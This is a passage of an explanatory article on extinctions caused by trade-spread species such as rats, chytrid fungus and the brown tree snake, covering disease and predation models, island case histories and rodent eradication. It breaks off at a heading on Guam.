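# Extinctions caused by rats, chytrid fungus and other organisms spread by trade, and what they suggest about AI

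## How a species carried by trade can drive others extinct

Trade carries rats in ships' holds, snakes in cargo and fungi on the skins of exported frogs, and some of these species have wiped out native ones where they arrived. *Summary for policymakers of the thematic assessment of invasive alien species* (Roy, Pauchard and colleagues, 2023), a review for the intergovernmental biodiversity body IPBES, reports that introduced species played at least some part in 60 per cent of recorded global extinctions.

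Species that cause extinctions usually escape a limit that mostly holds for predators and parasites with only one kind of victim. As such aQpredator or parasite kills its victims, they become harder to find, it starves or fails to spread, and its own numbers fall, so the last few victims should outlast it. Simple arithmetic shows how a species can escape this limit.

An alien species is one that people have moved, on purpose or by accident, to a region it did not reach by itself. An invasive species is an alien species that has established itself, spreads and does harm. *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* describes two definitions of "invasive" that biologists use, one based on rapid spread alone and another, which the International Union for Conservation of Nature supports, that requires harm. The second fits better here because the subject is extinction. A broader term, secondary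 agent, covers anything that one party's activity releases, such as an organism or a program, and that then spreads and does harm without further help from that party. For example, a few rats landed by a ship can spread across an island even if the ship never returns.

### From the hold to the forest

Most species that people carry abroad never become invasive. *A proposed unified framework for biological invasions* (Blackburn, Pyšek and colleagues, 2011) merged botanists' and zoologists' separate schemes into one sequence of four stages: transport, introduction, establishment and spread. A species can fail at any stage.

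Transport carries a species across the geographical barrier that had confined it, and introduction is its escape or release into the new environment. A zoo animal or garden plant must first get out of its enclosure or garden, but many fungi, invertebrates and small fish don't have to escape, because people unknowingly bring them straight into the new environment. According to Roy and colleagues, they usually arrive as stowaways in shipments or contaminants of traded goods. Ballast water, which ships take on in one port and discharge in another, moves thousands of marine animals every hour.

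An introduced population is established once it maintains itself by its own reproduction, which requires births to keep up with deaths over several generations. Whether they do depends on the species, the place and, to a large extent, how many individuals arrive. Small founding groups often suffer from an Allee effect, in which growth per individual rises with population size. Where the effect is strong, a population below some threshold shrinks, while a larger one grows. Members of the smaller population may, for example, fail to find mates. A failed introduction is therefore a poor guide to whether the next will fail. Blackburn and colleagues give the example of starlings in New York, which became established only after an earlier release had failed.

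To spread, a species must establish itself repeatedly in places less and less like the one where it arrived. Some species spread immediately, while others stay at low numbers for decades until something changes, such as the arrival of an animal that disperses their seeds. A few boom and then collapse on their own.

Blackburn and colleagues deliberately leave harm out of their scheme because it does not closely follow the stages of invasion. A single fox that reached Garden Island in Western Australia could do damage without any prospect of founding a population, and some widespread alien species seem harmless, though in most such cases nobody may have looked hard enough. But establishment matters a great deal for extinctions, because once a species is established, it can go on killing without further shipments, even if the trade stops.

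### Why a specialist disease should fade out first

The argument that a killer runs short of victims has its clearest form in epidemiology. The simplest model of an epidemic divides a host population into susceptible animals, at density S, and infected ones, at density I. If the animals mix at random, encounters between the two groups occur in proportion to S times I, and new infections arise at a rate βSI, where β, the transmission rate, reflects both how often animals meet and how easily a meeting passes the disease on. Infected animals leave their group by dying, at rate m, or by recovering, at rate v. The density of infected animals then changes as

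dI/dt = βSI − (m + v)I

and it grows only while S exceeds (m + v)/β. McCallum, Barlow and Hone (2001), in *How should pathogen transmission be modelled?*, derive this threshold and point out how much policy hangs on it: it is the reason authorities cull wildlife or livestock to stop an outbreak. Below the threshold each infected animal passes the disease to fewer than one other, on average, before it dies or recovers.

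Suppose the threshold is 5 animals per hectare and the disease arrives where there are 20. Each early case infects about four others. The number of infected animals rises until only 5 susceptible animals per hectare remain, then falls. Animals that are already ill still infect others during the decline, so the population keeps shrinking. If every infected animal dies and none breeds in the meantime, about 2 per cent of the population is still alive when the disease dies out, according to the equations.

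An epidemic can kill much of a population, but if the pathogen then dies out, the survivors can breed. De Castro and Bolker (2005), in *Mechanisms of disease-induced extinction*, start their review from the simplest models, in which a parasite has one host and spreads in proportion to the host's density. In these models the parasite always dies out before the host does. Few extinctions from disease had been recorded in any case. *To Lose Both Would Look Like Carelessness*, a 2006 paper on a disease of Tasmanian devils, reported no known case in which a pathogen with a single host had driven that host entirely extinct. *Infectious disease as a driver of declines and extinctions* (McCallum, Foufopoulos and Grogan, 2024) cites an earlier survey that attributed only 31 of 833 animal and plant extinctions to infectious disease.

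The figure of 31 is probably too low. A pathogen leaves few traces once its host is extinct, surveys from before its arrival seldom exist, and most extinctions have several causes. Even so, the baseline model looks roughly right about specialists, though it leaves out the situation of most hosts that die out.

### Ways past the threshold

The model tracks population density, but extinction depends on how many animals are left. If 2 per cent of animals survive an epidemic, a population of 200,000 falls to 4,000, while a population of 200 living at the same density on a small island falls to 4. Those four may all be male, or a storm may kill them, and if the species has a strong Allee effect, their numbers will decline even without such accidents. De Castro and Bolker found that a small population before the epidemic is one of the two factors cited most often in field studies of disease and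 extinction. An extreme example is *Partula turgida*, a Polynesian land snail whose last known members lived in a captive colony at London Zoo, where a microsporidian, a kind of single-celled parasite, killed them. McCallum and colleagues count this among the very few extinctions whose immediate cause was undoubtedly an infection, though other causes had already eliminated the snail from the wild.

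The threshold also depends on animals meeting less often as they grow scarce, which doesn't hold for the contacts that spread some diseases. The number of mates an animal takes in a season depends mostly on the habits of its species, and a mosquito will look for its next blood meal whether birds are common or rare. In such cases new infections arise at a rate βSI/N, where N is the total population and I/N is the chance that any given contact is with an infected animal. Epidemiologists call this frequency-dependent transmission. When the disease first arrives, nearly every animal is susceptible, so S and N are almost equal and cancel. Infections then grow whenever β exceeds m + v, regardless of population density. Reducing the population, whether through a cull or through the disease itself, therefore does nothing to stop the disease.

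The Tasmanian devil, the largest surviving marsupial carnivore, has a disease of this type. It is a contagious cancer whose tumour cells pass between devils through bites, mainly during mating. McCallum (2012), in *Disease and the dynamics of extinction*, judged that the tumour could wipe out its only host because its transmission depends weakly, if at all, on the number of devils. Devils have not gone extinct, and the 2024 review reports that their populations are evolving rapidly at genes related to disease resistance, which none of the equations so far allows for.

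Few real diseases follow either formula exactly. The 2001 paper reviewed small experiments on moths, caterpillars and the viruses and bacteria that infect them. Simple density dependence described transmission poorly in each experiment, though no single alternative fitted them all. A mixture of the two may be enough to remove the protection. In the model in *Host parasite population dynamics*, a disease that spreads mostly in proportion to density can still drive its host extinct if a small amount of transmission comes from contacts that stay as frequent when the host population shrinks.

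The remaining exception is a reservoir, the other factor that De Castro and Bolker found in many field studies. A reservoir is another host species, or the environment, in which a disease persists while a vulnerable host declines. In white-nose syndrome, a fungal disease of hibernating bats, the environment is the reservoir. The fungus survives in the caves where bats spend the winter, so a bat can catch it in a cave that holds hardly any other bats. It has caused local and regional extinctions in North America since 2006, yet it seems to have coexisted with European bats for millennia. Similarly, the amphibian chytrid fungus persists in tolerant frogs and tadpoles.

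Fenton and Pedersen (2005), in *Community Epidemiology Framework for Classifying Disease Threats*, worked out how strong a reservoir has to be. They put a target species next to a reservoir species in which the disease is permanently present, and then varied two things: how fast the reservoir infects the target, and how fast target animals infect each other. In each setting they ran the model 100 times with births, deaths and infections occurring at random. Steady infection from the reservoir could finish off the target species even where its members hardly infected one another at all. In the version of the model without chance events, extinction follows once the rate of infection from the reservoir exceeds

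mr/(m − r)

where r is the rate at which the target species reproduces and m the rate at which infected animals die. Take r = 0.2 a year. If infected animals die slowly, at m = 0.3 a year, the reservoir has to infect the target at a rate of 0.6 a year before the species is lost, because infected animals live long enough to do a good deal of breeding. If they die within weeks, at m = 10, the required rate falls to 0.204. The faster the disease kills, the closer the threshold comes to r itself.

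### One equation for diseases and predators

That limit leads to a much simpler model, which covers predators as well. Let S be the number of victims, r the rate at which they would grow if left alone, and k the rate at which each of them runs the risk of being killed. If k stays constant,

dS/dt = (r − k)S

and the victims die out whenever k is greater than r. The killer's numbers do not appear in the equation. All it assumes is that something other than this particular victim keeps the killing going: a tolerant host in the case of a disease, other food in the case of a predator.

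With r = 0.2 and k = 0.7 a year, the population shrinks at a rate of 0.5 a year. A starting population of 10,000 falls to about 820 after five years and 67 after ten, and drops below one animal in a little over 18 years. A population of a million, a hundred times larger, lasts only nine years longer. The gap between k and r matters much more than the starting population. At k = 0.25, the same 10,000 animals would take 184 years to disappear, long enough for people to notice and for the species to adapt, and at k = 0.15 they would not decline.

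For a predator, k = aP, where P is the number of predators and a is the risk that each one poses to any one victim. A newly arrived species can increase both.

An introduced predator kills prey at a higher rate when the prey are naive, meaning they have no evolved defence against that kind of predator because they never lived with one. (Hosts can likewise be naive to a disease, with no immunity and no past selection for resistance.) Naive prey may fail to recognise the predator's smell or shape, or may recognise it but respond ineffectively. *Novel predators emit novel cues* cites an estimate that alien predators have twice the impact on native prey that native predators have, and attributes this to naivety, as does much of the field. Island species are especially prone to naivety. Naivety can change over time. *Using effect size benchmarks to assess when alien impacts are actually alien*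 cites one case in which prey lost the ability to recognise predators within 130 years of isolation, and another in which prey regained it within one generation of the predators' return. The kill rate can therefore fall again, provided that enough animals survive the first years.

A prey species' naivety alone would not drive it extinct if the predator had nothing else to eat, because the predator would starve as its prey ran out. *Harnessing natural selection to tackle the problem of prey naïveté* gives two main reasons why native prey decline so badly: their defences fail, and introduced predators can reach very high densities, partly because they have plenty of other prey. On Guam, for example, the brown tree snake had lizards to live on as the birds ran out.

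Treating k as constant sometimes understates the risk to the victims. A predator needs time to chase, kill and eat each catch, which limits the share it can take when prey is plentiful. As the prey grows scarce, this limit falls away and each remaining animal faces a greater risk. A constant k can also overstate the risk, because a predator may stop looking for prey it seldom finds, some victims may live where the killer cannot go, and the victims may evolve. *Drivers of the likelihood of evolutionary rescue in response to novel infectious diseases*, which models whether hosts adapt in time, finds that the risk of extinction is generally higher where hosts have no means of adapting, and also where a reservoir adds to the infection that hosts pass among themselves. The constant-k model is best understood as describing what happens when the victims are not protected by changes in the predator's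 behaviour, by refuges or by evolution.

### Rabbits, cats and birds

Introduced predators often eat other introduced species as well as native ones. Ecologists call heavy predation on a native species hyperpredation when other prey, usually introduced, keeps the predator's numbers up. The standard model has a native bird, rabbits and cats on one island. Rabbits evolved under heavy predation and breed fast enough to withstand it, but many island birds evolved without it and breed too slowly to do so.

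As an invented example, suppose an island's bird population grows at r = 0.2 a year and each cat adds 0.002 to a bird's yearly risk of being killed. The birds can then withstand up to 100 cats. If birds are the only food and the island feeds 50 cats, the risk per bird, k, is 0.1 and the birds persist. Now someone releases rabbits, and the cats increase to 350. This raises k to 0.7, the case worked out above, and the birds are gone in a couple of decades. The rabbits do not harm the birds directly, but the number of cats now depends on the number of rabbits, so it does not fall as the birds decline.

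Something very like this seems to have happened on Macquarie Island, between New Zealand and Antarctica. Sailors discovered it in 1810, and cats and other predators followed. Taylor (1979), in *How the Macquarie Island parakeet became extinct*, found that the island's own parakeet nevertheless remained plentiful for 70 years. After people successfully released rabbits in 1879, cats increased greatly, as did wekas, a predatory flightless bird that people had also introduced. The parakeet vanished between 1881 and 1890. Nobody measured predation on the parakeets at the time, and Taylor writes only that it "presumably" intensified. Still, the bird's long survival alongside cats makes it hard to blame them alone, and the timing of its extinction fits the arrival of rabbits well.

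Extra prey does not always make things worse for native birds. *Rabbits protecting birds* (Bate and Hilker, 2012) adds to the simple model that cats can get in each other's way, compete for things other than food, and cannot hunt birds while busy with a rabbit. These features generally weaken hyperpredation, although interference and competition can strengthen it under some conditions. The time cats spend handling prey can even reverse the effect. If a rabbit takes up more of a cat's time than its nourishment is worth, rabbits act as a distraction, and the native bird ends up more numerous than it would have been without them. Bate and Hilker call this effect hypopredation and such unrewarding prey "poisoned prey".

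In the equation, rabbits raise P and lower a, and the birds' fate depends on which change is larger. Bate and Hilker show in a model that the net effect can favour the birds, but they don't show that this often happens on islands. A rabbit is a substantial meal for a cat, and on Macquarie the growth in the number of predators seems to have outweighed any distraction the rabbits provided. Still, their result is a good reason not to assume hyperpredation wherever two introduced species occur together.

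Diseases show the same two-sided effect. *Apparent competition and vector–host interactions* (Bonsall and Holt, 2010) describes a case in upland Britain, where ticks carry a virus that kills red grouse. Deer do not pass on the virus but they feed the ticks, so a moderate number of deer harms the grouse, but a large number draws so many ticks away that the grouse do better. Ecologists call the harmful effect apparent competition, because two species that share an enemy can look like rivals even if they never compete for anything.

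Sharing a predator with rabbits also makes the bird harder to save. *Rabbits killing birds revisited* (2006) corrected some faults in the earlier models and tested ways of protecting the bird. The corrected models still showed hyperpredation, but removing the cats was not always the best remedy. Controlling the cats could fail to protect the birds unless the rabbits were controlled at the same time.

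## Rats on islands

People took cats and rabbits to islands on purpose, but rats mostly travelled as stowaways. The three species that spread this way are the black rat (or ship rat), the brown rat (or Norway rat) and the smaller Pacific rat, which New Zealanders call kiore. Pacific rats reached New Zealand with Polynesian settlers in about 1280, and European ships brought the other two from the late eighteenth century. *Impacts of Introduced Predators on Seabirds*, by Towns, Byrd and colleagues, quotes a description of James Cook's *Endeavour* in which rats and cockroaches "swarmed throughout the vessel". It concludes that rats and house mice are probably the only predatory mammals that people spread to islands by accident.

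Rats can get ashore without a port by running along a mooring rope, drifting in on wreckage or swimming from a neighbouring island. They kept reaching new islands well into the twentieth century. *Reducing the rat threat to island birds* gives an average of 6.6 invasions per 20 years, with significantly more between 1941 and 1960. Biologists now think more than 80 per cent of the world's archipelagos have introduced rodents.

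Very few rats may be enough to start a population. Genetic tests on black rats caught on Lord Howe Island, off Australia, in 2021 indicate that the population had recently shrunk to perhaps two animals before growing back to about 100, according to Nixon and Harper (2025), in *Lord Howe Island Rodent Eradication Project*. Some arrivals fail, however. An expedition trapped a single black rat on Big South Cape Island, New Zealand, in 1955, and visitors in 1956 and 1961 found no more, but within a few years the species had overrun the island.

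New arrivals are also hard to catch, because rats that have plenty of natural food and few rivals take little interest in traps or bait. During the 2021 search on Lord Howe, staff used wax tags, which record the tooth marks of any animal that gnaws them. They checked the tags more than 39,000 times and found rat marks on five.

Rats eat seeds, fruit, insects, snails, eggs, chicks and bats. On Lord Howe they heavily affected 21 of the 27 native plant species monitored for seed and fruit loss, according to Scimex's *Lord Howe Island plants likely to recover now feral rats are gone* (2026). This varied diet can keep rat numbers up while a bird species becomes scarce, as in the constant-kill model.

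Birds that nest on the ground or cannot fly are the obvious victims, since a rat can walk to the nest and the parent may be unable to move its young or, if flightless, to escape. Seabirds that nest in burrows also breed late, lay few eggs and leave their chicks in the nest for a long time. Nesting in a tree gives less protection than one might expect, because black rats climb well. Species that evolved alongside native rats or other nest predators seem better able to protect their nests.

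### Lord Howe Island after 1918

Lord Howe is the forested remnant of a volcano, 600 kilometres east of mainland Australia, and covers 1,455 hectares. Its only native land mammals were two small bats, so its birds had no experience of rats. Three of its land birds had already died out by 1918. Lord Howe Island Museum's *Extinct Birds* attributes two of those losses to visiting sailors hunting for food, and the third, a parakeet, to settlers protecting their crops. House mice had lived on the island since about the 1860s.

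On 15 June 1918 the steamer *Makambo* ran aground near Neds Beach and stayed there for more than a week. Atlas Obscura's *An Australian Island Paradise's Century-Long Rat War* recounts that black rats drifted ashore on floating debris while the crew made repairs. Within two years the rats had reached plague numbers.

Five more land birds then disappeared. The Lord Howe starling had vanished by 1919 and the robust silvereye by 1923. In 1924 an observer described the fantail as "practically wiped out", and no later records exist. The thrush was extinct within six years of the grounding, and nobody has recorded the Lord Howe warbler since 1928. The silvereye and the warbler were full species, and the other three were subspecies that lived only on Lord Howe. Nixon and Harper also link rats to the loss of 13 invertebrate species and two plants.

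The evidence that rats caused the extinctions is mostly their timing. The island lost three land birds in the 130 years after Europeans first saw it, each with a known human cause, then five more in about a decade after rats arrived. This is strong evidence that rats caused the five losses as a group, but somewhat weaker evidence for any single bird. The thrush, for example, had been declining since 1913 because of people, cats, dogs, goats and pigs. Disease from introduced birds may have contributed to the loss of the warbler.

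Birds that nested above the ground were lost too. Of the five, the museum describes only the thrush as a ground nester. The fantail built on branches, the starling used holes in trees, and the silvereye sometimes nested in shrubs overgrown with vines. Yet the Lord Howe woodhen, a flightless rail, survived a century of rats, though in small numbers.

In the 1920s people released several kinds of owl on the island to eat the rats. The owls failed to control them, and the island's own small boobook owl later died out too. Rats may have killed it, or the new owls may have eaten it or taken its food and nest sites. The date of its extinction is uncertain because the last boobook calls, heard in the 1950s, could have come from introduced birds.

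### Big South Cape Island, 1963 to 1965

Naturalists knew the birds of Big South Cape before rats arrived, and watched many of the birds disappear. The island covers 1,040 hectares and lies 1.5 kilometres off Stewart Island, in the far south of New Zealand. Before the rats came, several animals that had vanished elsewhere still lived there. Māori families visited each autumn to harvest young sooty shearwaters, or muttonbirds. *The legacy of Big South Cape* (Bell, Bell and Merton, 2016) draws partly on the memories of Brian Bell and Don Merton, who surveyed the island in 1961 and took part in the later rescue.

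In 1961 Bell was discussing precautions with the families, because people had seen rats on the fishing boats that tied up to the shore. Black rats probably arrived on a fishing boat in or shortly before 1963. In May 1963 a muttonbirder noticed gnawed potatoes in his hut. When the families returned in early 1964, rats had eaten their stores and stripped the wallpaper to get at the paste.

Conservationists disagreed about what to do. Two local societies paid for warfarin, a rat poison, and people began to lay it around the huts in March 1964. Others opposed intervention, including Sir Robert Falla, who chaired the country's Nature Conservation Council. He thought it more important to monitor the island and expected birds and rats to reach a balance eventually, but the rats had other food all over the island.

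Bell visited in April 1964 and found most of the birds gone from the northern half of the island. When a rescue party arrived with the navy in August, most of the forest was silent. Robins and fernbirds had disappeared, and saddlebacks, a kind of wattlebird, survived only at the southern end. The party had to catch what birds it could in winter gales and find nearby rat-free islands for them.

The team could save only the saddleback. They moved 36 birds to two small islands, Big and Kaimohu, where they survived and bred. A second transfer, of 30 birds in 1965, failed because their new island had Pacific rats and wekas. Bell and colleagues describe the South Island saddleback as the first bird people rescued from imminent extinction and restored to a viable wild population.

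The other attempts came too late or went wrong. The party caught three Stewart Island snipe, but one escaped and the other two, both males, died in captivity. It also caught nine Stead's bush wrens, which were small enough to slip through the nets. Three died in the aviary, partly because rats had eaten many of the insects they needed. The party moved the other six to Kaimohu, where they failed to establish a lasting population. The last sighting was in 1972.

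Nobody tried to save the greater short-tailed bat, because zoologists didn't yet recognise it as a separate species. The last official sighting was in 1965, although bat detectors picked up unusual calls on a nearby island in 1999. Later surveys found no bats. Forest & Bird (1996) also includes a flightless weevil among the losses, which brings the total to four extinct animals.

At a national symposium on rodents in 1976, many eminent ecologists still refused to believe that rats had caused the bird extinctions on Big South Cape. They generally blamed habitat destruction for the decline of New Zealand's birds. Falla suggested that, starting with the rat from 1955, rats had lived alongside the birds for years before the rat population exploded. Bell and colleagues reject this because the visitors of 1956 and 1961 found no rats. The 1956 visitor had trapped Pacific rats on a neighbouring island,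 so he would probably have noticed any on Big South Cape.

The evidence that rats were the cause is very good here. People had harvested shearwaters on the island for several hundred years, and its land birds were still there in 1961. Three years later many were gone, while saddlebacks moved to rat-free islands nearby did well. The cause is less clear for the snipe, because wekas, introduced in the 1920s, had already reduced it to very low numbers. It is even less clear for the shearwaters. Their numbers fell between 1961 and 2006, but their burrows have not obviously become denser on islands since rats were removed, so something else is probably involved.

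### How many extinctions rats have caused

In a 2016 study, *Invasive predators and global biodiversity loss*, Doherty and colleagues tried to count the damage from introduced mammals worldwide. According to Deakin University's *Invasive predators major cause of extinctions*, they built a database from about 1,000 references and the Red List, the International Union for Conservation of Nature's catalogue of extinction risk. They recorded which predators these sources linked to each extinct or threatened species.

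"Invasive predators and global biodiversity loss" (Doherty et al., 2016) implicates 30 invasive predators in the extinction of 142 species (87 birds, 45 mammals and 10 reptiles), or 58 per cent of modern extinctions in these groups. In an article for The Conversation, Doherty and his colleagues link five species of rodent to 75 extinctions and cats to 63. They did not separate the rodents by species, but earlier work suggests that black rats threaten the most species, followed by brown and then Pacific rats.

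"Implicated" means a predator contributed, or that the sources say it did. It doesn't mean the species would have survived without that predator. The same species can also be counted under several predators. Doherty and colleagues found 738 extinct or threatened species affected by invasive predators. Cats affect 430 of them and rodents 420, a total of 850, so at least 112 species must be affected by both.

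It can be hard to tell how much of a decline rats caused. On Raoul Island, north of New Zealand, cats arrived in the early nineteenth century and brown rats after a shipwreck in 1921. Towns and colleagues report that the island's Denham Bay had 80,000 adult sooty terns in 1967, 1,300 in 1994 and none by 1997. Carcasses on the beach showed that cats killed many adults, but not how many eggs and chicks the rats had taken. On inhabited islands, hunting and forest clearance make the causes even harder to separate.

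Researchers can disagree sharply about such evidence. A 2025 article by Wallach and Lundgren concluded that there was no compelling evidence that cats and foxes were primary causes of Australia's mammal extinctions. *Investigating the Causes of an Extinction Catastrophe* rejects the article's analysis and conclusion. Big South Cape gives unusually direct evidence of what rats can do on islands, but nobody observed most of the 75 extinctions so closely. On the other hand, the total of 142 leaves out invertebrates and 23 species that the Red List classes as possibly extinct.

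### Comparing a thousand islands

One way to separate overlapping causes is to compare islands with different combinations of them. *Past and estimated future impact of invasive alien mammals on insular threatened vertebrate populations* (McCreless, Huff and colleagues, 2016) compared 2,656 breeding populations of 1,257 highly threatened or extinct vertebrate species on 1,024 islands. About a quarter of the populations, 651, had been extirpated since 1500, meaning that the species had disappeared from that island but may still live elsewhere.

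They fitted a logistic model, which estimates the probability p that a population is lost from the features of its island and the kind of animal it is. In simplified form, the part that concerns rats is

log[p/(1 − p)] = b₀ + b₁R + b₂A + b₃RA + …

where R is 1 if the island has rats and 0 if it does not, A is a measure of its area, and the b's are numbers that the researchers estimate from the data. The term b₃RA allows the effect of rats to change with island size. The full model also includes cats, pigs, a combined group of mongooses and the weasel family, rainfall, human presence and the type of native animal.

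Rats raised the risk for every group of native vertebrates. They were the only invader whose effect depended on island area, and they were more dangerous to some groups on small islands. McCreless and colleagues suggest that rats reach high densities there more easily and that prey have fewer places to hide. On uninhabited islands, rats mattered most for amphibians, reptiles, flying birds and flightless mammals, whereas cats strongly increased the risk for flightless birds. This fits the losses on Lord Howe better than it fits the usual association of rats with the loss of flightless birds. But many flightless species died out before 1500, so the data may miss the worst of the harm Pacific rats did to them.

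The model is moderately good at distinguishing lost populations from surviving ones. Given a random population of each kind, it assigns the higher risk to the lost one about 75 per cent of the time, or 70 per cent in tests on held-back data. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

McCreless and colleagues then applied the model to the populations that still exist. It predicted that 896 of the 1,998 would be lost without intervention, or at least 475 after the largest allowance for false alarms. Removing rats, cats, pigs, mongooses and members of the weasel family would prevent 75 per cent of the losses in the first case and 41 per cent in the second. These figures depend on treating a statistical association as cause and effect, and on populations recovering fully once the invaders are gone. The model does not predict when the losses would happen. Because it covers only species that are extinct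 or at serious risk of extinction, it cannot be used to estimate how often native animals live alongside rats without difficulty.

### Cats, rats and petrels on Little Barrier Island

Removing one predator can help another. On Little Barrier Island, a 2,800-hectare reserve in northern New Zealand, both cats and Pacific rats preyed on Cook's petrel, a burrowing seabird. Conservation staff removed the cats in 1980. The NZ Herald reported that a later study by Matt Rayner, then a doctoral student at the University of Auckland, found that 32 per cent of breeding burrows produced a fledged chick when both predators were present, but only 9 per cent did after the cats had gone. Rayner's explanation was that the cats had controlled the rats.

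Ecologists call this mesopredator release, in which a smaller predator increases once a larger one stops suppressing it. Imber, West and Cooper (2003), in *Cook's petrel (Pterodroma cookii)*, had already noticed that breeding deteriorated seriously after the cats were removed. Some other change on the island could have caused the decline, but the results of removing the rats supported the explanation. The Department of Conservation removed them in 2004, and breeding success the following season was 70 per cent, against 5 per cent in previous years, according to Te Ara's *Cook's petrel remains*. The sources differ over the low point (9 or 5 per cent) but agree on the pattern.

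The petrels were not necessarily better off with cats. Rats mainly take eggs and chicks, while cats also kill adults, and in a long-lived bird that breeds slowly, losing an adult harms the population much more than losing a chick. Nor do cats generally protect birds from rats. In the comparison by McCreless and colleagues, most native groups were at greater risk on islands with both predators than on islands with rats alone. It is safer for managers to remove both if they can, much as the corrected models of hyperpredation support controlling rabbits along with cats.

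### Removing rats with poison

Eradication means removing every individual of an invasive species from a defined area. Unlike ordinary pest control, it can fail if a single pair survives. In 1976 many experts thought eradicating rats was impossible, although Don Merton had already cleared brown rats from tiny Maria Island in 1959.

Russell and Broome (2016) explain in *Fifty years of rodent eradications in New Zealand* that a rat could feel ill after a small meal of earlier poisons and avoid the bait from then on. In the late 1970s manufacturers developed new anticoagulants, which stop blood from clotting and take several days to have a noticeable effect. By then a rat has usually eaten a lethal dose. The standard poison, brodifacoum, is one of these anticoagulants.

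The second problem is getting bait to every place where a rat might live. Helicopters with spreader buckets can cover cliffs and dense forest. From the mid-1990s, pilots used satellite navigation to follow planned lines and record where they had flown, so they could go back and fill the gaps. On inhabited islands, staff also have to bait houses, gardens and farms by hand. Native animals may eat the bait or the poisoned rats, so managers sometimes take vulnerable species into captivity until the danger has passed.

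*The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication as a key island restoration* (Spatz, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) covers 1,550 attempts to remove invasive vertebrates from 998 islands between 1872 and 2019. The success rate was 88 per cent overall, the same for rats (545 successes and 74 failures), and 73 per cent for mice. On inhabited islands it was 82 per cent across all species.

These rates leave out islands that the pests later reinvaded. That is a fair way to test the method, but less useful for judging whether an island will stay free of rats. Rats came back after 135 attempts, and counting those as unsuccessful would lower the figure for rats from 88 to 72 per cent. Spatz and colleagues also note that people tend to under-report failures. Most of the successes were on small islands, with a median area of about 10 hectares for rats.

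Lord Howe, with about 450 residents, was a much harder target. Planning began in 2001, but the community was divided, and in a 2015 survey only 52 per cent preferred eradication to continuing the existing rodent control. The campaign took place in June and July 2019. According to the Lord Howe Island Board's *Lord Howe Island Rodent Eradication Project* (2025), two helicopters spread 47 tonnes of bait over 85 per cent of the island, and staff set out more than 23,000 bait stations, including 4,300 inside buildings.

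The baiting almost eradicated the rats. Staff found what seemed to be the last one in October 2019, but in April 2021 a resident discovered more. DNA comparisons with samples from before the baiting showed that some rats had survived, as the island's biosecurity staff had believed. Managers and outside advisers had suspected a new arrival, because survivors should have multiplied and been noticed much sooner. By one calculation, two rats left in 2019 would have had at least 2,800 descendants by April 2021. The survivors may have taken a year to find each other, or the poison may have damaged their fertility.

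The teams used dogs, cameras, traps and poison bait mixed with avocado. By August 2021 they had accounted for 96 rats, and they had probably killed a few more that they never found. An intensive search in July 2023 found no sign of rats or mice. Nixon and Harper conclude that the 2019 campaign by itself did not eradicate the rats and that the first declaration of success was premature.

The surviving wildlife has recovered quickly since the rats were removed, though the five kinds of bird lost after 1918 are gone for good. Woodhen numbers have increased by more than 400 per cent, and Lord Howe Island Signal's *Back from the Brink* (2025) reported at least 1,638 of them. Breeding success in black-winged petrels rose from 5 per cent to over 50 per cent, and biologists rediscovered a tiny snail unseen for more than a century. Weeds have benefited too, since rats no longer eat their seeds.

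Mice are harder to remove than rats and can do similar damage where they are the only rodent. On Gough Island in the South Atlantic, mice eat into the bodies of living albatross chicks almost 300 times their own weight. Towns and colleagues report that the mice killed up to 60 per cent of Tristan albatross chicks. Conservationists tried to eradicate the mice in 2021 by spreading poison bait across the island, but some survived.

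New Zealand's Predator Free 2050 campaign aims to rid the entire country of rats, possums and stoats by 2050. A 2016 review by Russell and Broome found that the country had cleared predators from about a third of its islands larger than five hectares, but these made up only 10 per cent of its offshore island area. The North and South Islands, where most people live, are far larger and have no sea to keep predators from returning to cleared districts.

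In November 2026 mainland New Zealand still had no pest-free town, though Russell, in the far north, was close. The NZ Department of Conservation's *Landowner support key to Predator Free Russell success* (2026) reports that about 1,000 hectares of the peninsula around the town are free of rats and 2,000 are free of possums. The work took 7,500 traps, 10,500 bait stations and the support of about 98 per cent of landowners. Rats still occasionally swim across from nearby areas or arrive by boat.

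## The brown tree snake on Guam

The brown tree snake reached Guam by accident through ordinary shipping, much as black rats reached Lord Howe. Guam is a US territory of 541 square kilometres in the western Pacific, the largest of the Mariana Islands. Before the brown tree snake arrived, the island's only snake was a small burrowing species that people often mistake for an earthworm. The brown tree snake is native to Australia, New Guinea and nearby islands. It hunts at night, climbs well and can grow to three metres, though most of those on Guam are under 1.2 metres.

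In *Origin and Population Growth of the Brown Tree Snake*, Rodda, Fritts and Conry (1992) traced Guam's snakes using scale counts, which vary across the native range, and transport records. Both pointed to the Admiralty Islands, about 1,500 kilometres to the south, where the Allies had a large base during the Second World War. Ships carried salvaged equipment from there to Guam after the war, and a snake that sleeps by day in crevices would have been easy to overlook. The National Research Council's *The Scientific Bases for Preservation of the Mariana Crow* (1997) dates the first confirmed report to 1953. Earlier sightings of unidentified snakes near the military port suggest the species was established by the late 1940s.

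At most ten snakes founded the population, and possibly only one female carrying eggs, according to *Inferring the absence of an incipient population during a rapid response*. Inbreeding should have held back such a small group, and a genetic study from July 2026 offers a partial explanation of why it didn't. University at Buffalo's *How an invasive snake took over Guam* (2026) reports that researchers found more than 19,000 places in the snake's genome where DNA varies through duplication, deletion or rearrangement, many of them in genes for immunity and smell. Older sequencing methods had missed most of this variation. The researchers don't yet know whether the variation arose before or after the snakes reached Guam.

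For about 35 years, popular accounts, a few photographs and some museum specimens were the only record of the snake's spread. It had reached every part of the island by the late 1960s, but its numbers in each district peaked a decade or more after it arrived there. Bird losses followed the same path, beginning in central Guam in the 1960s. Birds in the north did not decline noticeably until about 1980, but most of them had gone too by the mid-1980s.

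### Ten of twelve forest birds

Guam had twelve native forest bird species when the snake arrived, and ten have since disappeared from the island. *Brown tree snake (Boiga irregularis) on Guam* (McCoid, 1991) lists eight of them. The other two are the reed warbler, last recorded in about 1969, and the Mariana crow, of which 20 to 40 still lived on Guam in 1996.

| Fate | Birds |
|---|---|
| Extinct everywhere | Guam flycatcher, Guam reed warbler, Guam's own forms of the rufous fantail and bridled white-eye |
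| Gone from Guam, but wild on other islands | Mariana fruit dove, white-throated ground dove, cardinal honeyeater, Mariana crow |
| Survived at first only in captivity | Guam rail, Guam kingfisher |

Island Conservation (2026) also gives a total of ten, but counts only two as extinct and six as surviving elsewhere. The counts probably differ because some biologists have placed the reed warbler and the white-eye in the same species as their close relatives on neighbouring islands. Higher totals, such as the National Research Council's 13, include seabirds that no longer breed on Guam. The two forest birds still on Guam are the Micronesian starling and the Mariana swiftlet.

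### How Julie Savidge identified the cause

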